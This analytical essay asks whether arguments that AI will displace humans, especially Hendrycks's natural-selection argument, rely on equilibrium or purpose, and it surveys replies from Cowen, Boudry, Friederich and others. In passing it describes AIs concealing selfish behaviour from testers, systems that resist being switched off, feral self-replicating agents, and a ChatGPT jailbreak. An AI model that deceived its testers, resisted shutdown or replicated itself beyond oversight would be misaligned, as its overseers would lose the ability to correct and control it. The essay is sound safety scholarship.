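# Do arguments that AI will displace humans assume equilibrium or purpose in competition?

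## The displacement argument and what it might assume

Displacement arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that competition will make humans lose ground to AI systems, whether or not anyone wants that result. An early version appeared in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines would come to dominate the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Recent versions come from AI safety researchers, evolutionary biologists and economists, and most borrow terms from biology such as fitness, selection and invasive species.

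Arguments that AI will displace humans borrow terms from biology, and those terms can carry premises. In an older view of nature, competition ends in a stable state where the better competitor has replaced the worse, and evolution moves toward a goal. Many ecologists have given up both ideas. Non-equilibrium ecology, for instance, studies communities that never settle because of disturbance, fluctuation, chance or their own dynamics. If the arguments about AI need either premise, they face a problem that has little to do with AI. Otherwise, critics will have to find other objections.

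### The argument in steps

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give a compact version of the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems vary. Many developers build many systems, with different features and abilities.
2. Developers copy the successful ones. A company builds its next model on its best current model, and rivals imitate it.
3. Organisations that rely on the successful systems gain on those that do not, much as a clothing company with industrial looms gains on one with manual looms.
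4. Work, money and decisions therefore pass from people to AI systems, and humans lose ground.

The variation and copying happen among AI systems, but the competition that hurts humans is among firms, armies and states that choose between software and staff. An accounting program's sales do not reduce how many children accountants have, so the two do not compete as strains of bacteria do. One AI system spreading faster than another therefore does not show what will happen to humans. The argument also needs the premise that organizations gain more by relying on AI than on people, and will continue to. Hendrycks and colleagues support this premise with a thought experiment about a new species of human that never dies of old age, thinks and acts 30% faster each year, and can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. They conclude that such a species would eventually have more influence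 over the future. That seems right if everything else stays the same, but much of the dispute is about whether it will.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection here means a change in a population's makeup that happens because some variants persist or multiply more than others. *The Units of Selection*, by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), provides the usual test for it by reducing Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ; different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) relabels the principles variation, differential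 fitness and retention, and argues that AI development meets all three. Fitness is the rate at which a variant multiplies or persists in a given environment. Retention is a looser requirement than Lewontin's heritable fitness, because Hendrycks requires only that each new version resemble the one before. He takes this reading from the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in frequency.

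Selection does not require competition for scarce resources. Lewontin points out that if two bacterial strains grow in more broth than either can use, selection still occurs as long as one divides faster. The slower strain's share shrinks even though its numbers keep growing. This matters for displacement because the human share of an activity can likewise fall while the number of humans doing it rises.

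The three principles describe a population that is changing, not one that has reached an end state. Lewontin notes that when a population is at equilibrium under selection, parents and offspring no longer resemble each other in fitness, so his third principle fails.

Whether AI satisfies these conditions is a matter of degree. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) contains the objection that modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single entities that cannot generate variants of themselves. A model on a server doesn't produce variants on its own, but developers create them when they retrain and modify it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may pass Lewontin's test but object that the test is minimal. Populations that pass it can still differ in how faithfully they transmit traits, how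 freely traits cross between lineages, and how much intelligent planning steers the process. Domesticated cattle, for example, pass the test even though humans control which variants reproduce.

It therefore matters who does the selecting. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, endorse a distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects humans to decide, at least at first, which AI lineages receive computing resources. Researchers disagree about how close AI has come to the open setting; Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to systems that have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting.

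### Four levels of displacement

"Displacement" can mean anything from losing a chore to going extinct, and people who argue that AI will displace humans do not always say which they mean. It helps to separate four levels, from least to most severe.

At the level of tasks, an AI system does something a person used to do, such as drafting emails. At the level of income, people lose their livelihoods; Hendrycks and colleagues foresee mass unemployment that leaves individuals dependent on the owners of AI systems. At the level of control, people stop making the decisions that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a process in which business moves too fast for humans to follow, which gives them reason to hand still more decisions to AI. At the level of existence, humans die out.

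Evidence for one level does not carry over to the next. A worker who hands a task to software may earn more by supervising it, and a person with no job may live on a pension or a dividend. Gorillas have lost control of their fate to humans but still exist. Yet some warnings about AI shift between levels. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems to an invasive species that could out-compete humans, which suggests a threat to human existence, and then conclude that humans would become a "displaced, second-class species", which is a loss of control. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry similarly warns, in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that evolvable AI (AI that multiplies with heritable variation) might "replace or at least dominate humans". These are different outcomes, and an argument could succeed for one and fail for the other.

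### What "equilibrium" can mean

The charge that an argument "assumes equilibrium" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to any of four premises, and an argument may depend on one but not the others.

An argument may assume that competition reaches a settled end state. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, do so fairly openly when they propose using game theory to predict the "potential evolutionary equilibrium of humans and AI". The economists Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make a related assumption and then check it. In their model, an AI lineage divides its effort between multiplying and serving humans, which slows its own growth. Humans help lineages recover from failures and may favour those that have served them. When the two populations evolve together, Lo and Zhao generally assume that AI behaviour sits at whatever mix grows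 fastest under current conditions. Their simulations show that this can be a rough approximation. In three cases, the median time to get close to the fastest-growing mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, which is about three centuries at the low end.

Competition can also reach equilibrium without a loser, since some populations settle into a stable mixture. The competitive exclusion principle rules out such mixtures only when two species are limited by the same resource in a constant environment.

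A separate premise is that the environment stays constant. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA replicate. In the presence of a chemical inhibitor, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage therefore depended as much on the inhibitor as on the mutant itself. For AI systems, the environment includes energy prices, chip supply, law and what customers will tolerate. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a second model around the idea that behaviour that used to succeed may no longer be the best available after the environment changes.

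A fitness ranking can change in a fixed environment and stay the same in a varying one. Some plants, such as tobacco's relatives, reject pollen that carries one of their own versions of a particular gene. Pollen with a rare version is rejected less often, so rare versions spread and common ones decline until all are equally common. The ranking changes with the makeup of the population, although nothing outside the population has changed. Lewontin thought that selection which depends on a population's composition "may even be the rule". In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, by contrast, the environment varies, with each generation bringing either normal conditions or a shock. But as long as the chance of a shock and the human response remain constant, the same type of lineage always has the highest long-run growth.

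Finally, stability concerns whether an outcome lasts once a population reaches it. In this sense, Hendrycks calls universal altruism evolutionarily unstable, since a few selfish individuals could exploit it. A population may never reach a stable outcome, and the outcome it does reach may not last. Suppose human control has made every AI lineage fully helpful, and helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation. The controls then end, and humans do not reward helpfulness in any other way. If a fully self-directed rival is present and shocks are rare, Lo and Zhao calculate that the helpful type falls to about 8% of its former abundance relative to that rival within one human generation (50 AI generations).

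### Goals and shorthand

Teleology explains a process by a destination it is supposed to be heading for. Boudry and Friederich find it in many early predictions about machine evolution, and in some recent ones. According to these predictions, natural selection drives life toward greater complexity and intelligence, so intelligent machines must be the next stage. Because this argument relies on the destination, it can be made without showing that machines have an advantage over humans in any particular contest.

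Much language that sounds teleological is harmless. Saying that a trait was "selected for" means that variants with the trait multiplied faster than variants without it. The biologist Leslie Orgel's remark that "evolution is cleverer than you are", which Hendrycks quotes, credits evolution with a mind only as a joke. One way to test a sentence is to try rewriting it using only variants, rates of copying and surroundings. "Machines are the next stage of evolution" can't be rewritten this way, but "Competition selects for deceptive AI" can, and it becomes a claim that could be checked.

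Engineers and executives have goals that affect which AI systems spread, just as a farmer's plans affect a herd. An argument can reasonably cite these goals without being teleological in the strict sense, which would mean attributing a goal to history as a whole.

### Direction and destination

A small calculation shows what is at stake in these distinctions. Take a population with two variants. The new one makes up 1% of it and grows 5% a year faster than its rival, at a continuous rate. The quantity to follow is the odds, the size of the new variant divided by the size of the old. They start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of e^(0.05t) after t years. For the new variant to reach 99%, the odds must reach 99, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times where they began. Setting e^(0.05t) equal to 9,801 gives

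t = ln(9801) / 0.05 ≈ 9.19 / 0.05 ≈ 184 years.

The new variant's share grows slowly at first, reaching 10% of the population after 48 years, half after 92 and 90% after 136. Starting rarer lengthens the wait, but by less than one might expect. A variant that starts at one in a million reaches 99% in about 368 years. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, AI lineages follow the same rule in the long run: the logarithm of the ratio between two types grows, on average, at the difference between their growth rates.

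The example does not show that displacement by AI would be slow. With an advantage of 50% a year, the 184 years shrink to 18, and some cases in nature are faster. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one kind of pollen outdoes another by 2.7 to 1, enough to cut the inferior gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. The new variant's yearly advantages must add up to 9.19, whether through a small advantage held for a long time or a large one held briefly. Years at a disadvantage subtract from that total. If the new variant leads by 5% a year for 60 years and then trails by 5% for another 60, its share climbs to about 17% and falls back to 1%.

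So a current advantage is enough to show that the new variant is gaining, which is true from the first year, but the new variant will replace the old one only if that advantage lasts, in this case for most of two centuries. Lewontin's conditions support the claim that a variant is gaining. His 1985 version, which Godfrey-Smith quotes in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, ends with the conclusion that a trait which meets them "may be expected to evolve", without specifying how far.

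Outcomes can also depend on chance events along the way. Lo and Zhao ran their coevolution model 1,000 times from one starting point, changing only the random sequence of shocks. Humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one illustrated run, five early shocks held back the AI population long enough for a growing human population to make helpfulness advantageous. In another, with one early shock, the human population declined toward zero.

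How much this matters depends on the level of displacement. A translator whose employer switches to software has lost the work this year, whatever happens in the next century, so an argument about tasks may need only a claim about direction. Extinction is an end state, so a claim about direction may not be enough to predict it. But because extinction is irreversible, the advantage that causes it doesn't have to be permanent. An advantage that would have faded after 60 years is enough if the last of the losers dies in year 59.

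### Questions for each case

Any case of competition, whether between beetles or between AI systems and people, can therefore face the same four questions.

- What is being competed for? It may be food, customers, computing power or authority, and sometimes, as with the bacteria in excess broth, it is nothing scarce at all.
- How long must the advantage last for the claimed outcome to follow?
- What could interrupt it? Candidates include a changed environment, a reversal in the ranking, and a run of bad luck.
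- Can the loser persist when rare? In the 184-year example it cannot, because the old variant's disadvantage is just as large when it is nearly gone. In Lo and Zhao's model it depends on whether AI systems can recover from failures without human help. If they cannot, a shrinking human population leaves them exposed to the next shock, their numbers collapse, and humans recover.

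## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors AIs

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in a 2023 paper that several later writers on AI evolution set out to answer.

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

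Hendrycks words the premises more cautiously than the conclusion. If selection only *may* dominate, it follows at most that influential AIs may be selfish. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) drops most of the caution and gives the third step as "Future AI Agents Will Have Selfish Tendencies".

All three steps are about which AIs will spread. The title's claim that selection favors AIs *over humans* depends on a separate comparison of human and AI fitness. A reader could accept either the steps or the comparison without accepting the other.

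### Why selection might take over

Hendrycks supports the first premise with a hypothetical story. Companies begin by giving AI systems small jobs such as writing emails. People check the output, but after months or years without a correction, checking seems like a waste of money and they stop. Instructions also become vaguer. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed briefs finds it can just ask for a new campaign. Open-ended jobs require more authority, so the company also lets the AI spend its money, direct other AIs and decide who works there. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

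Users also set different limits on their systems. One firm tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The second system can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so it tends to earn more and rivals copy it. After many rounds of copying, most systems have weak limits, although nobody set out to weaken them.

In a military example, decision-makers believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, and that refusing while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. If they think defeat would end their state, they may accept the 10% risk. This example doesn't depend on what happens in the long run, because the pressure to give AI weapons more autonomy comes from one decision in one war.

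The commercial case assumes somewhat more. Delegating to AIs has to be profitable even after the costs of errors, lawsuits and lost customers, and has to stay profitable until the reluctant firm runs out of money or starts delegating too. That might take a few years, long before competition reaches a settled end state. But some customers may want human work and pay for it, and the scenario leaves out firms that serve them.

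Hendrycks offers a short history of AI design as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules in Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing itself, so nobody wrote its strategy. Large language models then learned arithmetic and coding from text without anyone planning it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to give bomb-making instructions. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that competition made them do it. Deep learning also solved problems that hand-written rules could not, so a single developer with no rivals might have made the same choice.

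### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls a system's behavior selfish when it increases the spread of the system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has a motive. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Another is the lion that kills cubs fathered by a rival, which leads their mother to mate again sooner. He also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans.

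In an appendix, Hendrycks adds that AIs that help each other but not humans also count as selfish. Similar AIs carry similar information, so helping each other spreads it, much as a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects relatives who share its genes. He also distinguishes selfishness from self-preservation and power-seeking, since hoarding power or refusing to take risks for relatives can lower fitness.

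This definition makes the second premise easier to defend but less informative, because the claim that selection favors whatever spreads its own information is nearly circular. The claim that this happens "at the expense of humans" could still be false, since wheat, for example, has spread its genes over much of the world's farmland by feeding people.

Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. At the lower levels of displacement, AI could clearly cause harm without being selfish in the everyday sense, since an accountant loses the same job whether the firm buys obedient software or a scheming AI.

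To show that AIs would spread at human expense, Hendrycks goes through the ways altruism evolves and argues that none would make AIs altruistic toward humans.

- Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer. He expects advanced AIs to have about as much reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens.
- Altruism toward relatives spreads, according to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, when r × b > c. Here r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the giver. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his point survives.) Between humans and AIs r is close to zero, so almost no benefit would be large enough.
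- A group that includes humans will beat a group made up only of AIs if the humans add something. He doubts that they would, and compares a mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers.
- Moral reasoning might lead an AI to a principle that is bad for humans, such as replacing people with machines that get more pleasure from the same energy. It might also lead to a principle that protects humans, which the AI then ignores.

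Reciprocity and group membership fail as reasons for AIs to help humans only once people have nothing left to offer. Before then, helping humans could be advantageous, as it sometimes is in Lo and Zhao's model, where selection can favor a mix of helpful and self-directed behavior.

### Are AIs fitter than humans?

Hendrycks lists several advantages that he argues will make AIs fitter than humans. Microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. At the low end, an AI could do 11 days of human thinking in one second. AIs can copy themselves exactly, while people need nine months and then about 20 years to produce a working adult who shares only half of each parent's genome. A person can maintain 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI might maintain millions. He concludes that AIs will be more capable and fit "no matter the dimension". Hendrycks and colleagues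 call it an unfortunate truth that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

Most items on this list are abilities, but a system's fitness depends on how often people or machines copy it and keep it running. A mediocre program on every phone is therefore fitter than a brilliant one in a laboratory. Hendrycks connects ability to fitness by treating automation as a sign that selection favors AIs over humans. This holds for which of them performs a task. To extend it to which of them survives, he would also have to show that AIs or their owners will take the land, energy or income that people live on.

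He gives part of that step in a table of things that evolve, from languages to car designs. He thinks only the AI agents in the table can reduce humanity's fitness to zero. Car designs are not agents, political parties cannot exist without people, and most other organisms do not compete closely with humans. But the claim that AI agents could exist without people is a prediction about future machines and the factories and power stations that support them.

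The list also leaves out legal advantages that people have over AIs, such as the right to own data centers. Hendrycks seems to think these advantages matter, because he recommends that governments withhold rights from AIs for several decades so that people can keep influencing which systems spread.

### The browser example

Hendrycks's main example of selection outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple static pages. As the web grew, developers added tabs, video and pop-up blockers, and users moved to the browsers that had them. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer for a time, since some websites required it and users could not remove it. But the browser became known as slow and insecure, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology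 as Google's Chrome.

The example illustrates selection well but gives little support to the idea of a settled end state. Older browsers declined as the web changed, and nothing suggests that Chrome will be the last to lead. Incumbent browsers held off better competitors for years. Microsoft stayed in the market by adopting Chrome's technology, somewhat as bacteria take up genes from other bacteria. Apart from the help Internet Explorer got from its monopoly, browsers spread mainly by pleasing their users, which is closer to what Hendrycks's critics expect of AI than to what he expects.

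### Signs of an equilibrium premise

Some of Hendrycks's wording suggests an end state. His argument that universal altruism is unstable relies on the idea of an "evolutionarily stable outcome", which he takes from the biologist John Maynard Smith. But if a state is unstable, we can infer only that a population will leave it, not where the population will go.

Maynard Smith's hawk-dove model shows the difference. Two animals meet over food worth 4 units. "Hawks" fight, while "doves" share with each other and give way to hawks. Two doves get 2 each, and a hawk takes all 4 from a dove. When two hawks meet, one wins the food and the other loses 10 units through injury, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. In a population of doves, a lone hawk gets 4 while the doves get 2, so hawks spread. When hawks make up a share p of the population, their average payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p), and the doves' is 2(1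 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.4, so hawks stop spreading at 40% of the population.

Universal altruism can be unstable without the typical individual becoming selfish. Hendrycks notes that stable equilibria in nature often include a mix of individuals, some of them deceivers. To reach his conclusion, he would need to add either that conflict does little harm to AIs or that a selfish minority ends up with most of the influence. He may mean the second, since he writes about the "most influential" AIs.

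Hendrycks also predicts that unrelated AIs will converge on similar traits, much as eyes and camouflage evolved independently in many lineages. He expects AIs to become useful, to appear more useful than they are, to preserve themselves and to seek power. Convergence requires only that different lineages face a similar pressure for long enough, so it doesn't imply that evolution is heading toward a goal. For example, where people sometimes switch systems off, systems that are awkward to switch off will tend to outlast the others. If buyers or regulators began to insist on a good off switch, the advantage would reverse. The prediction therefore depends on the pressure lasting, but it doesn't require the population to reach an equilibrium.

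If AIs will lead on every dimension, Hendrycks also doesn't need to assume a constant environment, because AIs would remain the better competitors however conditions changed. Without that universal advantage, a forecast has to assume which conditions will hold. But a universal advantage is a large premise, since one lasting human advantage, such as legal ownership, would make the outcome depend on conditions again.

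He comes closest to a true equilibrium premise with what he calls fitness convergence. Suppose AIs can edit their own values. Those that care about anything besides spreading will spend resources on it and lose ground to those that don't, until competition has eliminated every other value. This describes an end state, and the time needed to reach it depends on how much the other values cost. Imagine a lineage that cares about beauty and grows 0.1% more slowly per generation as a result. For a rival without that cost to go from 1% of the population to 99% takes

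ln(9801) / 0.001 ≈ 9,190 generations.

If an AI generation lasts a year, that is longer than recorded history. If it lasts an hour, it is about 383 days.

Hendrycks thinks several generations of AIs could pass in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. At that speed, even small disadvantages could matter before laws or energy supplies had changed much. But an AI's environment would consist largely of other AIs, which would be changing just as fast. Even a million generations of selection will not bring a population to equilibrium if each generation changes the conditions the next one faces.

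### Signs that he does not need one

Elsewhere, Hendrycks describes a world that never settles. He expects AI populations to stay varied because real environments are "constantly changing" and variety protects against shocks, just as planting several kinds of seed keeps one disease from destroying a farmer's whole field. He also warns that arms races could leave AIs in "perpetual conflict", and notes that such races in nature often leave species no better off than their ancestors. His expectation of lasting variety is in tension with fitness convergence, which would remove variety at least in what AIs value.

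Hendrycks thinks that selection is certain once a few basic conditions hold, but that its intensity depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are, and how hard companies and countries compete. This is a significant concession, because weak selection might change a population too slowly to matter before something interrupts it.

Hendrycks thinks people could end the competitive struggle by coordinating on an unprecedented scale, and he closes by urging companies and nations to try. He also allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that humans might control AI fitness forever, but he considers both unlikely by default.

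Hendrycks also does not treat the outcome as a goal. He criticizes Larry Page, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton for viewing machines as humanity's natural or welcome successors, and says such thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress. Evolution left people with an appetite for sugar and fat that harms them when food is plentiful, and he sees no reason to trust that it will lead to a good future. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies who might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs.

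Some of Hendrycks's phrasing suggests that evolution has a purpose, as when he warns that evolutionary pressure "may try to subvert" any constraint. But the warning doesn't depend on purpose, because variants that happen to get past a constraint leave more copies than those it stops.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when biology and economics have many such models. He wanted a model to include two ideas.

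The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. The second comes from the economics of contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and may have other aims. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can in theory get the best result by letting the agent take all the gains and losses from its work. An agent that dislikes risk would want some protection from bad luck, which would weaken its incentive to work hard. Cowen expects risk-averse AIs to shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then disfavor shirking.

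Cowen's complaint about Hendrycks's method is fair. Hendrycks illustrates bad incentives partly with anecdotes, including one about a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. Cowen thinks another, about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty, is probably false. More important, Hendrycks gives no model, so a reader cannot tell how large an advantage selfish systems would need or how long it would have to last.

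Hendrycks and Cowen are closer than the tone suggests. Hendrycks himself puts usefulness first on his list of traits that spread. He worries that people reward what looks useful, and that the gap between looking useful and being useful may grow once AIs know more than the people judging them. Contracts require humans to have something to offer. Cowen limits both of his ideas to an early period, so the two disagree mostly about what comes afterward. Neither estimates how long the early period will last.

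A formal model could also bring in an equilibrium assumption that the verbal argument lacks. Cowen himself describes what risk-averse AIs would do "in the final equilibrium". Economists often solve such models for the point at which nobody gains by changing strategy, which is convenient but doesn't show whether anyone reaches that point. Researchers have since built several models of selection among AIs, including one in Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

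### Breeding or natural selection?

Since Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may pass Lewontin's test, they ask what kind of selection it undergoes. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", a framework that places each population along several dimensions. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and variation comes mostly in small steps. AI development differs from this because companies borrow from one another, engineers redesign systems in large steps, and, most important, people with foresight choose which systems to keep.

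Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He relies on Lewontin's minimal meaning, which covers dog breeding, to show that AIs undergo selection. But the tendency toward selfishness belongs to blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them, so Boudry and Friederich conclude that the result depends on what the breeder wants. They add that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed lethal ones while fully controlling their reproduction.

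Hendrycks had already answered this objection in his appendix. He argues that the people who nominally choose an AI are often doing what competition requires. When someone selects an AI in order to be more competitive, he writes, "this is easily interpreted as natural selection", and on that view nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection. A developer who selects against selfishness may achieve little, because someone else will build a more selfish and fitter system. And once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it.

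This reply shows that human choice alone does not make AI safe, but not that competition will favor selfishness. Markets reward whatever buyers and regulators insist on. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich argue that nuclear energy has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its safety standards.

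They acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. The difficulty of understanding it does not by itself worry them, because breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, though occasionally a crop turned poisonous. It seems more serious that users may never discover that an AI has misled them, and that someone who loses a job to an AI usually had no say in buying it. A plane crash, by contrast, is public, and passengers have an obvious interest in avoiding one.

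*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that because people select AI for usefulness, a system that flatters users and confirms their unrealistic beliefs is a likelier danger than one that wants to dominate them. Hendrycks also predicted that AIs would use flattery to appear useful. By his definition, a system that spreads by flattering people in ways that harm them is selfish, so the disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means.

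Deception is a harder problem for the domestication view. An AI that understands what people are selecting for could hide the traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, which threatens to make the argument circular. They also see no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers responding. Hendrycks offers an explanation that avoids the circularity. In a large population, a few AIs happen to conceal bad behavior better than the rest. Testers remove the ones they catch, so concealment becomes more common. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because some people behave well only when they might get caught.

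In a hypothetical population of 1,000 AI variants, 800 cooperate, 190 are openly selfish, and 10 are selfish but conceal it. Each round of testing removes 90% of the openly selfish variants and 20% of the concealers. After two rounds, the 800 cooperators remain, along with about two openly selfish variants and six concealers. Testing has selected for concealment among the selfish variants, raising the concealers' share of that group from 5% to 77%. But their share of the whole population has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. To spread, they would have to multiply over 25% faster than the cooperators between tests to make up for the 20% that each test removes. The example doesn't show whether selfishness would give them that large an advantage once people use the systems, which is the original dispute.

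Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. They think selection could then produce systems that resist being switched off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, part of a 2026 exchange in the journal *PNAS*, Boudry still held that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

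They add that even autonomous AIs might escape blind selection by planning their own evolution. People could still lose to a well-planned successor as easily as to a blindly evolved one. The suggestion extrapolates from the past, reasoning that because human intelligence has taken over some of the work of natural selection, greater intelligence should take over more. They call the idea tentative and speculative and attribute no purpose to the trend, but it comes closer to predicting an end point than most of what Hendrycks writes.

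### What the argument needs

Hendrycks's argument that AIs will take over tasks and income requires only that their advantage last long enough for employers to act on it. For humans to lose control, the advantage must last longer, because people can sometimes take back decisions they have handed over. He describes several ways they could lose that ability: AIs become part of power grids and financial systems, people forget how to manage without them, and switching them off becomes as impractical as shutting down the internet to build a safer one. After that, humans might not regain control even if AIs lost their original advantage.

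The argument therefore does not need an equilibrium if there is a ratchet, a mechanism that lets losses of control accumulate and stops people from reversing them. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect one but does not estimate how strong it would be or how soon it would take effect.

Hendrycks's more extreme claims require further assumptions. For fitness to replace every other value, selection would have to keep acting in the same direction for enough generations to remove even values that reduce fitness only slightly. For AIs to reduce humanity's fitness to zero, their advantage would have to last until no humans were left, with nothing helping the survivors recover as their numbers fell. Both conditions might hold if AIs outperformed humans on every dimension, but someone who doubts this can still accept that people may lose work or control.

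Cowen, like Boudry and Friederich, disputes Hendrycks's claim that the AIs that spread will be the ones that harm people. None of them accuses him of assuming an equilibrium, which would be an objection to a later step in his argument. To answer them, Hendrycks would need to show that selfish systems multiply faster than docile ones while people still choose which systems spread, and that this continues until the ratchet takes hold.

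## The 2026 dispute over AI that evolves on its own

Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs could become dangerous if people lost control of which ones reproduce. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*, that current research is moving toward such a loss of control. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith. Boudry disagreed in an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a commentary in *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied there in July.

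Both sides think blind evolution among AIs would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how soon such evolution could happen and how badly it would end. Both argue from biology about how it would end, and both can slip into assuming an end state. Müller and colleagues sometimes write as if a good enough replicator must eventually take what humans need, while Boudry writes as if rivals in nature tend to limit each other.

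### Breeders and ecosystems

In what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard, and variants that copy themselves, take resources or evade restrictions become more common because nothing stops them. Most evolution in AI today fits the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions for language models and keep the ones that work best. AutoML-Zero built short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

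Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control. Müller and colleagues think this record is a poor guide to AI, because breeders chose traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive the people testing it. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is good evidence that skill does not create a motive to escape. It is weaker evidence about the ability to escape, because skill at chess is of little use for escaping and skill at writing software is more useful.

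The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the result to decide whether to keep it. Müller and colleagues describe techniques like this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, two standard sets of coding problems, so people still decide which agents reproduce. He seems right about the present system. But an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting agents, so the designers no longer produce the variants and only choose among them.

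A developer can also lose control over which versions of its model spread. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy and modify it. A social media platform may then favor versions that keep users hooked, and a criminal may favor versions that evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. Because those people wanted different things, they produced variety rather than a single dominant type. He accepts that some breeders of AI will have bad aims, just as tobacco companies did, but he attributes the resulting harm to those aims rather than to blind evolution.

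Why an AI trait spreads affects how long its harm lasts, though someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent AI may not care about the reason. A trait that spreads because people want it should become rarer when they stop wanting it or when a government fines them for it, but one that helps a system copy itself can spread without anyone wanting it.

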